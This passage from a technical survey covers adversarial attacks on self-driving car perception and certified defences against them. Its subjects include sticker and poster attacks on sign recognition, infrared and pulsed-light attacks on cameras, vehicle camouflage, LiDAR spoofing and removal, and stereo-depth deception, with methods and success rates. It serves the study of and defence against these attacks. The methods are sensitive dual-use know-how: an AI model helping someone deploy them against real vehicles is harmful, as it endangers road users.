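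Developers can train a network to make proofs easier, but the network becomes much less accurate. Kaulen trained six such networks for the competition and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. At the CIFAR-10 perturbation budget of 8/255, the network with the highest certified accuracy reached 35.49% and classified only 57.19% of unaltered images correctly. The best network on the RobustBench leaderboard is far more accurate on both unaltered and attacked images, but its robustness has not been proven.

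Limited computing time also makes it hard to compare certified networks. At the smaller budget of 2/255, one of Kaulen's networks had a certified accuracy of 66.04% and a wider version had 60.28%. The verifier ran out of time on 6.58% of the images for the narrower network and 14.33% for the wider one. The true robust accuracy could therefore be as high as 72.6% for the narrower network and 74.6% for the wider one, so it is unclear which is more robust.

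A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. In the main track, NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, gave 94 answers that the organisers counted as incorrect or unsupported, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. ACT reported proofs of all 200 vision-transformer properties, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. Its result remains unconfirmed because the organisers could penalise a false proof only if another tool found a counterexample, and the designers of these problems had already removed most images for which they could find a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

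Rounding is another difficulty because many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact. Computers round at every step, so a result very close to the boundary between two labels can change with the software or hardware. A car maker would need to verify the version of the network that runs on the car's chip and allow for rounding.

### Certified defences against patches

An adversarial patch can change its pixels by any amount but covers only a limited area. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) relies on this limit. It covers parts of the image with masks, chosen so that at least one hides the whole patch wherever it is. In an image 224 pixels wide, a square patch with 2% of the pixels is about 32 pixels wide. If each mask is 64 pixels wide, six positions along each side are enough, which makes 36 masks.

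The defended classifier works as follows:

1. Apply each mask separately and classify the 36 masked images. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. If they disagree, take each image whose label differs from the majority and add every mask to it as a second mask.
3. If all the labels for such an image agree, return that label. Otherwise, discard it and try the next.
4. If no image passes, return the majority label from the first round.

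To certify a test image, the developer checks that the network classifies the clean image correctly under every possible pair of masks. If an attacker then adds a patch, at least one first-round mask hides it completely. The image with that mask gets the correct label, so the 36 masked images cannot all get the same wrong label. A wrong label also fails the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the correct label. An image whose first mask already hid the patch passes the second round, because it gets the correct label under every second mask. The classifier therefore always returns the correct label.

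On ImageNet, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of unaltered images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 62.1% against one square patch covering 2% of the pixels. Earlier certified defences reached only about 55% on unaltered images. If a stop sign 75 cm wide filled the picture, such a patch would be about 11 cm wide. This guarantee doesn't cover several patches on the same sign unless the developer designs the masks for them, which takes more computation.

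With 36 masks, the network has to classify at least 36 images for every original, or 1,080 a second for each sign at 30 frames a second. If its answers for the masked images differ, it may have to classify as many as 1,296 images for a single frame, so an attacker may be able to slow the system down without changing its answer. *PatchCURE* (2023) is designed to reduce this computation by allowing masks on features from partway through the network, so that the early layers don't have to run again for every mask.

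A car also has to find objects before it can classify them, and a patch can make an object detector miss a pedestrian. *DetectorGuard* (2021) introduced the first provable defence against such hiding attacks. It certified only about 30% of the objects in the VOC image collection and 10% of those in COCO, even when the patch covered 1% of the image's pixels and was far from the object.

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) raised the certified share by about 10 to 40 percentage points, depending on the test. It draws horizontal and vertical lines across the image, hides each side of each line in turn, and runs the detector on what remains. Some of these partial images exclude the patch but still contain enough of the pedestrian to detect. It then adds any new boxes to those from the full image. Performance on unaltered images fell by about 1%, but the detector has to run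 twice for every line. Ten lines in each direction would mean 41 runs per frame, including the full image.

ObjectSeeker's guarantee sets a lower standard than ordinary detection, because an object counts as found if a box with the right label covers enough of it, even if the box is much too large or too small. The guarantee also does not cover patches that create false objects, which could make a car brake unnecessarily.

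PatchCleanser was still the best certified defence for images with a single label in 2025, according to *PatchDEMUX*, which extends it to images with several labels. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, 2026) uses text descriptions of traffic signs to train classifiers. Accuracy rose by up to 12.5 percentage points under shadow attacks and 13.2 points under attacks with natural light, and the method adds no computation while the car is driving. However, this defence has no proof, so a stronger attack could reduce these gains.

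### Signs, views and lighting outside the guarantee

A certificate covers only changes within one budget around one image. Suppose the sun comes out and every value in a 32 by 32 colour image rises by 30 levels. The L2 norm of this change is about 6.5, ten times the radius in the stop-sign example, although a person would hardly notice any difference in the sign. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a test with dark and bright photographs of ten kinds of German traffic sign, in which ordinary classifiers reached only about 50% accuracy when the brightness changed.

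Verifiers can check a network against camera movement if someone translates the movement into ranges of pixel values, but so far only for tiny movements. In one set of competition problems, the camera moves by amounts such as a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees, and the verifier α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 properties. Between two frames, a car in town traffic moves tens of thousands of times farther than that hundredth of a millimetre.

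Another set replaces the camera with a network that generates pictures of a vehicle ahead at a chosen distance. The verifier checks whether a second network estimates that distance correctly. Only five input numbers are needed to cover a continuous range of distances and surroundings. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 problems. The proofs apply only to the generated pictures, and a real camera may record something the generator never produces.

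Certified accuracy also depends on the choice of test images. The 62.1% for PatchCleanser estimates how often the defence would hold on similar images, but it doesn't guarantee that the defence will hold on a new image from the road, because certification requires the correct label, which the car doesn't know. Test sets also don't cover everything a car will encounter. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists rare signs, regional differences in design, and images with blur or glare as continuing problems for sign recognition.

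None of these image certificates covers what the vehicle does. ObjectSeeker might guarantee a box around a pedestrian's legs, but the planning software also needs the pedestrian's distance and direction of movement. Verifiers can analyse a steering or braking network together with equations for the car's motion, for example to prove that the car keeps a safe distance for a set time. These proofs usually start from a few numbers, such as speed and distance, and assume that the perception system measured them correctly.

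## Printed signs, stickers and projected light in front of a camera

An adversarial pattern on a real sign has to keep causing recognition errors as the car approaches. In 2017, researchers disagreed about whether this was possible.

### The dispute over printed stop signs

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that adversarial stop signs are not a practical threat to self-driving cars. They photographed real stop signs from a car and altered 100 of the pictures with three digital attacks, so that the object detector YOLO would find nothing in them. They deliberately made the changes much larger than usual, shifting pixel values by up to 51 out of 255 with the fast gradient sign method. They then printed the clean and altered signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 m and 1.5 m. Because the paper is 21 cm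 wide and a real stop sign is 76 cm wide, these distances correspond to about 1.8 m and 5.4 m from a real sign.

At 0.5 m, YOLO detected 65% of the clean signs but only 29% of those altered by an iterative attack similar to PGD, a relative detection rate of 45% (29/65). At 1.5 m the relative rate was 96%, and the team concluded that distance destroys the perturbation.

However, the detection rate for the altered signs hardly changed, falling from 29% to 27%. The relative rate rose because YOLO now found only 28% of the clean signs, leaving few for an attack to affect. Another of the team's measures supports its conclusion better. The share of altered signs that no longer fooled the detector once printed rose from 32% to 86%. But distance did not weaken every pattern. For signs altered with the fast method to fool a sign classifier, the relative detection rate fell from 70% to 23% between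 0.5 m and 1.5 m, probably because those patterns were coarser and easier to see from a distance.

Lu and colleagues also attached larger prints, still smaller than a real sign, to a stop sign and drove towards it several times. On one drive, YOLO labelled the sign a sports ball in two frames and a stop sign in the rest. They argued that a car could ignore such errors by taking a majority vote over recent frames. But they had computed each perturbation for a single photograph, and they left open whether someone could design a pattern that fools the detector from most positions.

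### Robust Physical Perturbations

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed such a pattern. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), searches for the perturbation δ that minimises

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + the average over all views i of J( f( xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ) ), y\* ).

Here f is the classifier, y\* is the wrong label the attacker wants, and J is a loss that is small when the classifier gives that label.

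M is the mask, a grid of ones and zeros the size of the image. Multiplying δ by M removes every change outside the permitted areas, including the background, which the attacker cannot control. The team shaped the mask like graffiti so that people would take the stickers for ordinary vandalism. The first term penalises large changes inside the mask, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This penalty replaces the fixed budget ε of most digital attacks.

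RP2 deals with changes in distance by averaging the loss over many views of the sign. The views xᵢ are photographs taken from different distances and angles and in different light, along with copies that the team cropped or brightened by computer. A pattern that works only from 0.5 m does badly on this term because its loss is high in all the other views.

Tᵢ is the alignment function. If the sign looks smaller and tilted in a photograph, Tᵢ shrinks and tilts the stickers in the same way. The search therefore finds one set of stickers fixed to the sign, instead of a different pattern for each photograph.

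The non-printability score (NPS) penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. For each colour in the pattern, it multiplies the differences between that colour and every printable colour. It then adds up these products across the pattern. If a printer can produce only black (0) and white (1), a mid-grey of 0.5 scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while white scores 1 × 0 = 0.

Eykholt and colleagues tested RP2 on two classifiers they had built, one for American signs and one mainly for German signs. In the laboratory, they photographed a real stop sign from 15 combinations of distance (1.5 to 12 m) and angle (up to 60°). With black and white stickers on the sign, the American classifier classified it as "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 photographs. The margin was sometimes narrow. In one photograph, the classifier gave the speed limit a probability of 37% and the stop sign 31%. Stickers that formed graffiti-style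 words succeeded in 10 of the 15. With a similar set of abstract stickers, the German classifier classified the stop sign as "Speed Limit 80" in 12.

The team then filmed the sign with a smartphone from a car, starting about 76 m away and driving at up to 32 km/h, and tested every tenth frame. The stickers produced the intended label in 84.8% of these frames with the American classifier and 87.5% with the German one. The American classifier classified a clean stop sign correctly in every sampled frame. A majority vote across the frames of the stickered sign would still have given the wrong label.

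RP2 needs white-box access, and the team cropped the sign out of each image by hand before classifying it. With looser, partly random crops, the stickers produced the intended label only 70% of the time with the American classifier and 60% with the German one, though they still caused a misclassification in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively. Later tests examined how such signs affect a complete driving pipeline or a car on sale.

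### Hiding an object and making a false one appear

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) reported that Faster R-CNN, a standard object detector, still reliably found the stop signs that had fooled the RP2 classifiers. They suggested that a detector is harder to fool because it chooses its own boxes and rescales the contents, which can disrupt a carefully placed pattern.

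The team nevertheless made Faster R-CNN miss a stop sign. It took frames from videos of a camera approaching stop signs, found the box with the highest stop-sign score in each frame, and adjusted the sign's surface to lower the average of these scores. The resulting pattern conspicuously changed the whole sign, and small stickers worked only occasionally.

Even the most extreme pattern's success depended heavily on the background. When the sign was in front of trees, Faster R-CNN detected a bright version of the altered sign in 1 of 35 frames, compared with 29 of 35 for a clean sign. When the sign was against the sky, the network detected the altered version in 22 of 24 frames at close range. Blurring away fine detail did not restore detection, although it did defeat small perturbations made for a single image. Eykholt and colleagues reported that an improved version of RP2 could fool detectors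 without manual cropping.

These are hiding attacks, which make the detector miss a real object. In an appearing attack, it reports an object that isn't there. To hide a stop sign, the attacker has to suppress every bounding box that would reveal it, in nearly all frames, until the car can no longer stop in time. An appearing attack needs only one convincing box in enough frames for the tracker to accept the false sign.

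A car that misses a stop sign may drive into a junction, while a car that detects a false 5 km/h limit on a motorway may brake suddenly and be hit from behind. An appearing attack doesn't require anyone to touch a real sign, since the pattern could be on a billboard, the back of a van or a T-shirt.

### Posters that a detector takes for signs

Older appearing attacks adjust individual pixels. The resulting pictures look strange and noisy, and they often fool only the detector they were made for. One fooled its target, YOLO v3, in 98.6% of digital tests but fooled seven other detectors in only 0.5% to 20.4%.

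*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DiffSign, a method that searches among pictures an AI image generator can produce. It adjusts the generator's inputs until a detector classifies the picture as the chosen sign. It also discourages features that people would recognise, such as the word "STOP".

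The method exploits a difference between human and machine vision. When the team left the word "STOP" out of pictures based on a stop sign, people recognised a stop sign only 19% of the time, but the detector reported one in 82% of images. When the team left out the shape instead, the detector's rate fell to 62%.

The team printed the pictures as 60 cm square posters and filmed them at several angles from up to 30 m away. The camera had the same focal length and resolution as the cameras in Baidu Apollo, an industrial driving system. The table shows the share of frames in which the detector reported the false sign.

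| Light | False stop sign | False 5 km/h limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny, about 18,000 lux | 85.4% | 97.7% |
| Cloudy, about 7,000 lux | 74.7% | 98.8% |
| Night, about 80 lux | 47.8% | 96.6% |

The overall success rate was 83.3%, but the result for the stop sign at night was weak. Distance also mattered more for some detectors than for others. On a sunny day, with the camera straight in front of the poster, Faster R-CNN falsely detected a stop sign in every frame out to 30 m. YOLO v4 did so in every frame within 10 m, but in only 17% of frames between 25 and 30 m.

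In a driving simulator, the car stopped for the DiffSign poster in all ten runs but never for the older pixel-based picture. In road tests, YOLO v3 had recognised the older picture only from about 15 m away. A car at 50 km/h covers that distance in about 1.1 seconds, which leaves it little time to react. The false signs also appeared on the displays of two commercially available cars in 97% of drives past the signs.

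An attentive driver might still notice something odd about the posters. Of 121 people surveyed, only 21% thought the picture contained a real sign, but only 41% thought they might see such a picture in daily life.

Existing patch defences gave little useful protection. One reduced the attack's success rate to 44%, but the detector then found only 4% of real signs. With another, the detector still found 97% of real signs, but the attack succeeded 83% of the time.

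### Infrared light on signs

Many camera sensors respond to near-infrared light, which people cannot see. A filter can block it, but some driver-assistance cameras use infrared to see better at night.

In *Invisible Reflections* (2024), a team used infrared laser reflections to make recognition networks misread traffic signs. In tests with four infrared-sensitive cameras and two kinds of network, the attack's success rate reached 100% indoors with everything stationary and was at least 80.5% outdoors with a moving vehicle. The attack did not require the networks' weights, and a driver would have seen nothing unusual. A certified defence gave false guarantees in at least 33.5% of cases, because a laser reflection can exceed the limit within which a certificate holds. The team then designed a detector that uses the physical properties of the reflections and caught 96% of the attacks.

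*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) tested the attack with the camera moved sideways to imitate different positions in a lane. The average success rate was over 90% in almost every position. The researchers also drove past the altered sign outdoors, starting from 30 m away, at 10 and 30 km/h. They expect the attack to work on other cameras because their sensors respond similarly to near-infrared light.

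Earlier infrared attacks used fixed patterns or continuous light, and often powerful lasers. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) describes an infrared display that draws a pattern by spinning quickly. An attacker can change the pattern or switch it on for a chosen moment, so a road inspection at another time might not reveal the attack.

### Pulsed light into the camera

Many cameras use high dynamic range (HDR) imaging for scenes with both bright and dark areas. They take several exposures in quick succession, short ones for the bright areas and long ones for the dark areas, and merge them into one picture. The merging software is designed for light that stays the same across the exposures. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) shone a pulsed light at cameras so that some exposures received more of it than others. This can make the merged picture too dark or too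 bright.

The team tested seven cameras indoors and an eighth in a car. Indoors, it compared the pulsed light with steady light of the same measured brightness and with flashes at random frequencies, to separate the effect of the pulses' timing from ordinary glare. On an iPhone 16 Pro, half of the frames were at least 80% darker under the pulsed light than under steady light. On a Wyze security camera, 33.7% of frames were that much darker. Three other cameras mainly produced brighter pictures. On a camera without HDR, 27.0% of frames lost at least half their brightness, so flashing light can also disturb ordinary image processing.

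The eighth camera belonged to a comma 3X, an add-on driver-assistance device, in a parked car. The team placed the light 3 m in front of the camera, at the same height. In 23.0% of frames, the image of a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness. The images of a speed limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter, with glare around them. The device's screen stopped showing a planned path, but the team did not observe the detector or the planning software and does not claim that either failed.

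The parked-car test compared the pulsed light only with no light, so ordinary glare may explain part of the result. In the team's simulations, the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 m, a distance a car at 50 km/h covers in 0.7 seconds. In simulated daylight, brightness changed by less than about 8%. The experiment is therefore evidence of a weakness in cameras at night and at close range, but only weak evidence of danger to a moving car.

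Domeke and colleagues also tested a defence that discards any exposure whose brightness is inconsistent with the reference. It identified the corrupted exposure in all 756 simulated night scenes and reduced the median brightness error from 60.46% to 12.60%. The prototype added 109 milliseconds per picture, which is longer than a camera running at 30 frames a second takes to capture three frames.

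### Camouflage for a whole vehicle

Newer driving systems often combine images from cameras around the car into an internal map of the scene from above, called a bird's-eye view, and then find vehicles in this map. A patch on one side of a vehicle has little effect because it covers too little of the vehicle and is visible from only some angles. In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) therefore covered an entire vehicle with a pattern.

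One camouflage method compares two internal maps of the same simulated scene, one with the camouflaged vehicle and one without it. It adjusts the paint to make the maps as similar as possible in the area around the vehicle. The vehicle occupies only about 3% of the map, so comparing the whole map gives the search mostly irrelevant information. In simulation, the normally painted vehicle had an average precision of 0.618, a detection score from 0 to 1. Camouflage based on the whole map reduced the score only to 0.612, while camouflage based on the area around the vehicle reduced it to 0.191.

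For the physical test, the team stuck the printed pattern on a full-size Audi and photographed it with a six-camera rig. They took 150 samples of each paint scheme from different distances and directions. The camouflage prevented detection in 49.60% of the cases where the network used to design it had detected the normally painted car. The average for three other networks was 51.18%. An older camouflage, designed to fool single-camera detectors, prevented detection in 29% to 43% of such cases across the same four networks.

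In some of these successful attacks, the network may have detected the vehicle but put the box in the wrong place. A detection counted only if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes was at least half of the total area they covered together. For a car 4.8 m long, a box of the right size falls below this threshold if it is more than 1.6 m too far forward or back. Such an error could affect the planning software, but the self-driving car would still have detected a vehicle nearby.

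Retraining on 500 camouflaged examples raised the main network's score in simulation to 0.615. A smaller version recovered only to 0.479, compared with 0.721 for normal paint. An attacker could design a new camouflage against the retrained network. The pattern fits only one shape of vehicle, so an attacker would have to redesign it for another.

### What the success rates depend on

The success rates in these studies are not directly comparable because the researchers counted different things.

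| Study | Attack | Test conditions | What counts as a success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | Stickers, American classifier | Drive from 76 m at up to 32 km/h | Sampled frame with the intended wrong label | 84.8% |
| Ma and colleagues | Posters | Up to 30 m, three light levels | Frame with the false sign | 83.3% |
| Lyu and colleagues | Vehicle camouflage, black-box | Photographs from several distances and directions | Normally detected car no longer detected | 51.18% |
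| Domeke and colleagues | Pulsed light | Parked car, light 3 m away | Frame with the cone at least 50% darker | 23.0% |

Eykholt et al. and Lyu et al. counted only cases in which the network handled the clean object correctly. Physical tests need this check because networks can miss clean objects too, as the poor detection of clean signs at 1.5 m in the A4 experiment shows.

Tests should also change distance and angle together, as they change on the road. A sign 3 m to the side of the camera's path is about 6° from straight ahead at 30 m and about 31° at 5 m. Ma and colleagues varied the angle in their main test, but compared detectors only with the camera straight in front of the poster.

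Pasting a pattern into photographs by computer is a poor substitute for these tests, because it can understate or overstate the pattern's effect. DETR, another object detector, reported the false stop sign in 42.0% of pasted images but in 99% of frames from the real poster. YOLO v4 reported it in 78.6% of pasted images but in 64% of real frames.

The slower a car approaches a sign, the more images it records. At 30 frames a second, it records about 324 frames over the last 30 m at 10 km/h, but only 65 at 50 km/h. If a test car slows down near the sign, close-range frames make up a larger share and can largely determine the success rate. Neighbouring frames also resemble each other, so hundreds of frames from two drives are much weaker evidence than the same number from many drives on different roads.

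The share of frames in which an attack succeeds does not determine what the car will do, even if it is measured perfectly. Suppose an attack hides a stop sign in 52 of the 65 frames at 50 km/h, a success rate of 80%. If the detector finds the sign in the first 13 frames, the car has about 24 m left and can stop, provided that its software retains the detection. If the detector finds the sign only in the last 13 frames, the car has at most 6 m left, which is too little to stop. If the 13 detections are spread evenly, a tracker that requires several in a row may never confirm the sign.

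Memory makes an appearing attack, in which the detector reports a sign that isn't there, more likely to succeed. Ma and colleagues note that commercial sign-recognition systems often remember a sign after detecting it. Their false stop sign could fool such a system on every approach at night, even though the detector reported it in fewer than half of the frames.

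## Attacks on LiDAR, depth cameras and combined sensors

A self-driving car's other sensors help more against camera attacks that hide obstacles than against those that change how a sign is read. LiDAR can detect a pedestrian the camera has missed, but it can't distinguish a 50 speed limit sign from an 80 sign. Attackers can also mislead the other sensors directly.

### How LiDAR measures distance

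A LiDAR sends out a short laser pulse and times its reflection. The distance to the object is

distance = c × t / 2,

where c is the speed of light and t is the time until the reflection returns. If t is 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), the object is 30 m away. The LiDAR repeats this measurement in many directions and collects the results in a point cloud, a three-dimensional set of points in which an object detector looks for vehicles and people.

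A simple LiDAR cannot distinguish the reflection of its own pulse from another laser pulse of the same kind. A false pulse that arrives 100 nanoseconds early makes an object appear 15 m too close. A false pulse can only move a point nearer or farther along the beam. In an injection attack, the LiDAR version of an appearing attack, the attacker arranges such points into a false object. In a removal attack, the LiDAR version of a hiding attack, the attacker displaces a real object's points. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack*, a 2026 paper, notes that researchers consider removal more dangerous because it is more likely to cause a fatal collision.

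### False objects made with laser pulses

The earliest attack, in 2015, sent the LiDAR's own pulses back to it after a delay, so the false object could never be closer to the car than the attacker was. Later attackers predicted when the LiDAR would fire next, which let them place false points between themselves and the car.

In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), researchers injected false points in several patterns into the perception software of Baidu Apollo, but none of the patterns produced an obstacle. They then searched for an adversarial example, using a model of Apollo's detector and the processing steps around it. According to *Exorcising ''Wraith''* (2023), this search found patterns that produced false cars in Apollo, but the same patterns did not fool two other detectors, PointPillars and PointRCNN.

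A year later, in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Cao and colleagues presented an attack that needed no knowledge of the detector, along with two defences. A real car close ahead returns about 2,000 points and blocks the view behind it, while attackers at the time could inject only about 200. One defence checks whether the points fit the way a real object would block the view, and it reduced the average attack success rate to 5.5%. The other builds information about what blocks the view into the detector itself, and it reduced the rate to about 2.3%.

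Better equipment then undermined the assumption behind these defences. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, injected more than 6,000 points, enough to draw a complete car. However, they could draw a chosen shape on only one of the LiDARs they tested, the VLP-16, an old model that nearly all earlier studies had used.

Newer LiDARs fire at slightly irregular times to avoid interference from other LiDARs. An attacker therefore can't predict when the next pulse will fire, so the false points scatter along the beam. The typical error ranged from 1.5 m to 110 m, depending on the LiDAR. Sato and colleagues put these errors into a mathematical model of the attack and tested how often PointPillars still detected the false car in 15 simulated scenes.

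| Data used to train PointPillars | Success with regular timing | Average success with irregular timing |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 100% | 30% |
| Lyft | 100% | 90% |
| nuScenes | 100% | 100% |
| Waymo | 100% | 16% |
| Apollo (private data) | 88% | 10% |

The same sensor protection was almost useless with some detectors and very effective with others. The networks trained on Lyft and nuScenes data could recognise a car from as few as 10 points. This made them easy to fool with scattered false points, but also made it harder to hide a real car from them. A developer who tunes a detector against only one kind of attack may therefore make it more vulnerable to the other.

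### Erasing real objects

Irregular timing is a weaker protection against removal attacks, because the attacker can flood the LiDAR with pulses without predicting when it will fire. False pulses then overwrite nearly every true reflection, and the object's points end up at random distances. In one outdoor test by Sato and colleagues, five real cars disappeared from the output of Apollo's detector for more than 10 seconds.

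A second protection is pulse fingerprinting, in which the LiDAR sends a pair of pulses with a particular gap between them and ignores reflections with a different gap. This reduced the success of removal attacks on detectors by an average of 63%, compared with 35% for irregular timing. It reduced the success of injection attacks by only 3%, because about 100 false points still got through, which is enough for many detectors to report a car.

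The team also simulated a car driving at 40 km/h towards another vehicle, with Apollo in control. When flooding began with the car at least 18 m from the other vehicle, the car crashed in every run with three of the LiDARs. When it began at 10 m, the car crashed in one of 30 runs, presumably because it had already detected the vehicle and begun to brake. With the fingerprinted LiDAR, the car did not crash in any of 70 runs under attack.

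More complicated fingerprints would be harder to imitate, but they shorten the sensor's range. Eye-safety rules limit the total laser power, so a LiDAR that uses N pulses for each measurement has to divide the power among them, which reduces its range by a factor of roughly √N. Using four pulses instead of one would cut a range of 200 m to about 100 m.

### Tests on moving cars

Until recently, researchers had attacked LiDARs that were stationary or moving at walking pace. In 2025, *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, reported tests on a private road with a car driving at up to 60 km/h. The researchers used a roadside device to track the car's LiDAR from about 110 m away and try to hide a pedestrian standing near the lane.

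They also designed a removal attack that uses partial knowledge of the LiDAR's scanning pattern to counter fingerprinting. The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian. The results without an attack come from separate drives, and the attack results are for 60 km/h.

| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon, no attack | Livox Horizon, attack | Hesai AT128 with fingerprinting, no attack | Hesai AT128 with fingerprinting, attack |
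|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |

On the Livox Horizon, the attack clearly worked all the way to 20 m, the braking distance at 60 km/h with no reaction delay. On the Hesai, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time between 20 and 30 m with or without the attack, so the 50% is no evidence that the attack worked at that distance. The effect was large farther away. The team made only four drives at each speed and used different detectors for the two LiDARs, so the table doesn't show how much fingerprinting itself helped.

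A human drove the car in these tests. In a separate test, the open-source driving software Autoware controlled a small vehicle with an older LiDAR. The vehicle stopped 7 m before an inflatable car when there was no attack, but drove into it at up to 5 km/h during the attack. When the team injected a false wall instead, the vehicle braked from 15 km/h to a stop and remained stopped while the attack continued.

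Autoware detected obstacles in this test by grouping nearby LiDAR points, without a neural network. Adversarial training wouldn't have prevented the crash, because the points belonging to the obstacle were missing from the data. Flooding leaves an unusual random scatter of points, so Sato and colleagues recommend that cars check for this pattern and respond cautiously, for example by slowing down. They acknowledge that their equipment is expensive, and they had no access to the LiDARs that Waymo builds for its robotaxis.

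### Shaped objects, mirrors and interference

An attacker can also mislead a LiDAR-based detector without using a laser, by putting an object with a carefully chosen shape on or near the road. The LiDAR measures the distances to the object correctly, but the detector misinterprets the resulting points. *Exorcising ''Wraith''* describes an object that a detector mistakes for a car much larger than the object.

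A mirror deflects the LiDAR pulse, but the sensor calculates the point's position as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line, so the point appears in the wrong place. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) studies this kind of deception. Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues, in *Invisible but Detected*, exploit the shadows in LiDAR data, the empty areas where an object has blocked the beam. They tested their attack at distances of 1 to 14 m and reported that a check on the detector's boxes stopped it every time.

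*PhantomLiDAR* (2025) found that attackers can also disturb a LiDAR's internal circuits with electromagnetic interference instead of light, even though manufacturers test for such interference. Adding a fingerprint to the laser pulses doesn't protect those circuits.

### Stereo cameras and repeated stripes

A stereo camera estimates distance from two images taken side by side. Software finds the same detail in both images and measures how far it has shifted between them. The distance is

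Z = f × B / d,

where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the distance between the cameras and d is the shift in pixels. If f is 1,000, B is 0.3 m and the shift is 30 pixels, the object is 10 m away.

Repeated patterns make the right match hard to find. Suppose the object has identical stripes 10 pixels apart. Even when the cameras work correctly, the software may match a stripe with its neighbour and measure a shift of 40 pixels, which would put the object 7.5 m away, or 20 pixels, which would put it 15 m away.

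A September 2026 University of Florida press release, *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*, reported this weakness in several sensors, traditional algorithms and AI models. Sara Rampazzi's team, working with two Japanese universities, projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system of the car behind underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger a response such as braking. Fences and other ordinary objects can cause similar errors without an attacker.

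The release gives no success rates, distances or number of drives, and the team will not present the study until November. The release also overstates its case by calling the weakness "previously overlooked". *DepthVanish* (2025) notes that researchers already knew repeated textures could mislead stereo networks in digital tests. Those textures worked poorly when printed, but adding regular gaps between them made the attack much stronger. The resulting striped patches fooled a commercial depth camera, Intel's RealSense.

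The Florida team developed defences against the matching error itself. For traditional algorithms, its software detects a repeated pattern and avoids choosing the wrong match. The team also modified the AI models to respond differently to such patterns. These defences could help with patterns the developers never collected for training, although the release gives no failure rate.

Other patterns make an obstacle seem farther away. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covers a whole vehicle with a texture that makes it blend into the background in the depth map. In simulation, the approach also worked on a model of a person.

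### Scratches and tape on the sensor

An attacker who can touch a parked car can alter the sensor itself. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) used scratches on a camera's lens or cover to change the distances a network estimated. Marking the cover of only one camera in a commercial stereo pair also made the estimated depth wrong, even though the other camera had a clear view. A stereo pair needs both images to calculate depth, so its second camera is not an independent check on the first.

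Software defences only partly corrected the error. In daylight, two of them left about 30% to 45% of the shift in depth uncorrected. Training the network on scratched images did not stop an attacker who designed new scratches against the retrained network.

An attacker can affect LiDARs as well as cameras by putting a particular tape over the sensor. Researchers in Munich presented this attack in *Perspective-Shift Attacks Against Optical Perception Sensors* at the VehicleSec conference in August 2026, and Laskov (2026) describes it in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*. Laskov gives no success rates, so his account doesn't show how reliably the attack works.

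An attacker has to touch each car, which limits how many they can reach. But the tape travels with the car, while a roadside poster affects only cars that pass it. An operator can reduce this risk by inspecting the sensors before each trip, which is easier for a robotaxi fleet with its own depot than for a private owner.

### What sensor fusion adds

The case for sensor fusion depends on sensors failing independently. If a camera and a LiDAR each miss one obstacle in 1,000, and their errors are unrelated, both will miss the same obstacle only once in a million. But an attacker can try to make both sensors fail at the same time.

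The difficulty of an attack also depends on how the car combines its sensors. If the car brakes whenever either sensor detects an obstacle, an attacker has to fool both to hide a pedestrian but only one to make the car brake unnecessarily. If both sensors must detect the obstacle, fooling one is enough to hide a pedestrian, but causing unnecessary braking requires fooling both. Many modern systems replace such explicit rules with a network that learns how much weight to give each sensor.

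*Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) provides the clearest evidence that fusion makes attacks harder. The team first reproduced a simple attack that injects up to 200 false points into the LiDAR data, which often fooled three LiDAR-only detectors when the false car was close ahead. Such simple attacks could not disrupt systems that combined LiDAR with a camera, because the camera images showed no car where the false points were.

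The team then designed an attack that keeps the data from the two sensors consistent. A camera measures an object's direction well but its distance poorly, so the attacker places false LiDAR points in line with a real car, nearer or farther away. The camera image still shows a car in that direction, but the false points lead the system to misjudge its distance. The method is called a frustum attack, after the pyramid-shaped region of space that corresponds to a box in the camera image.

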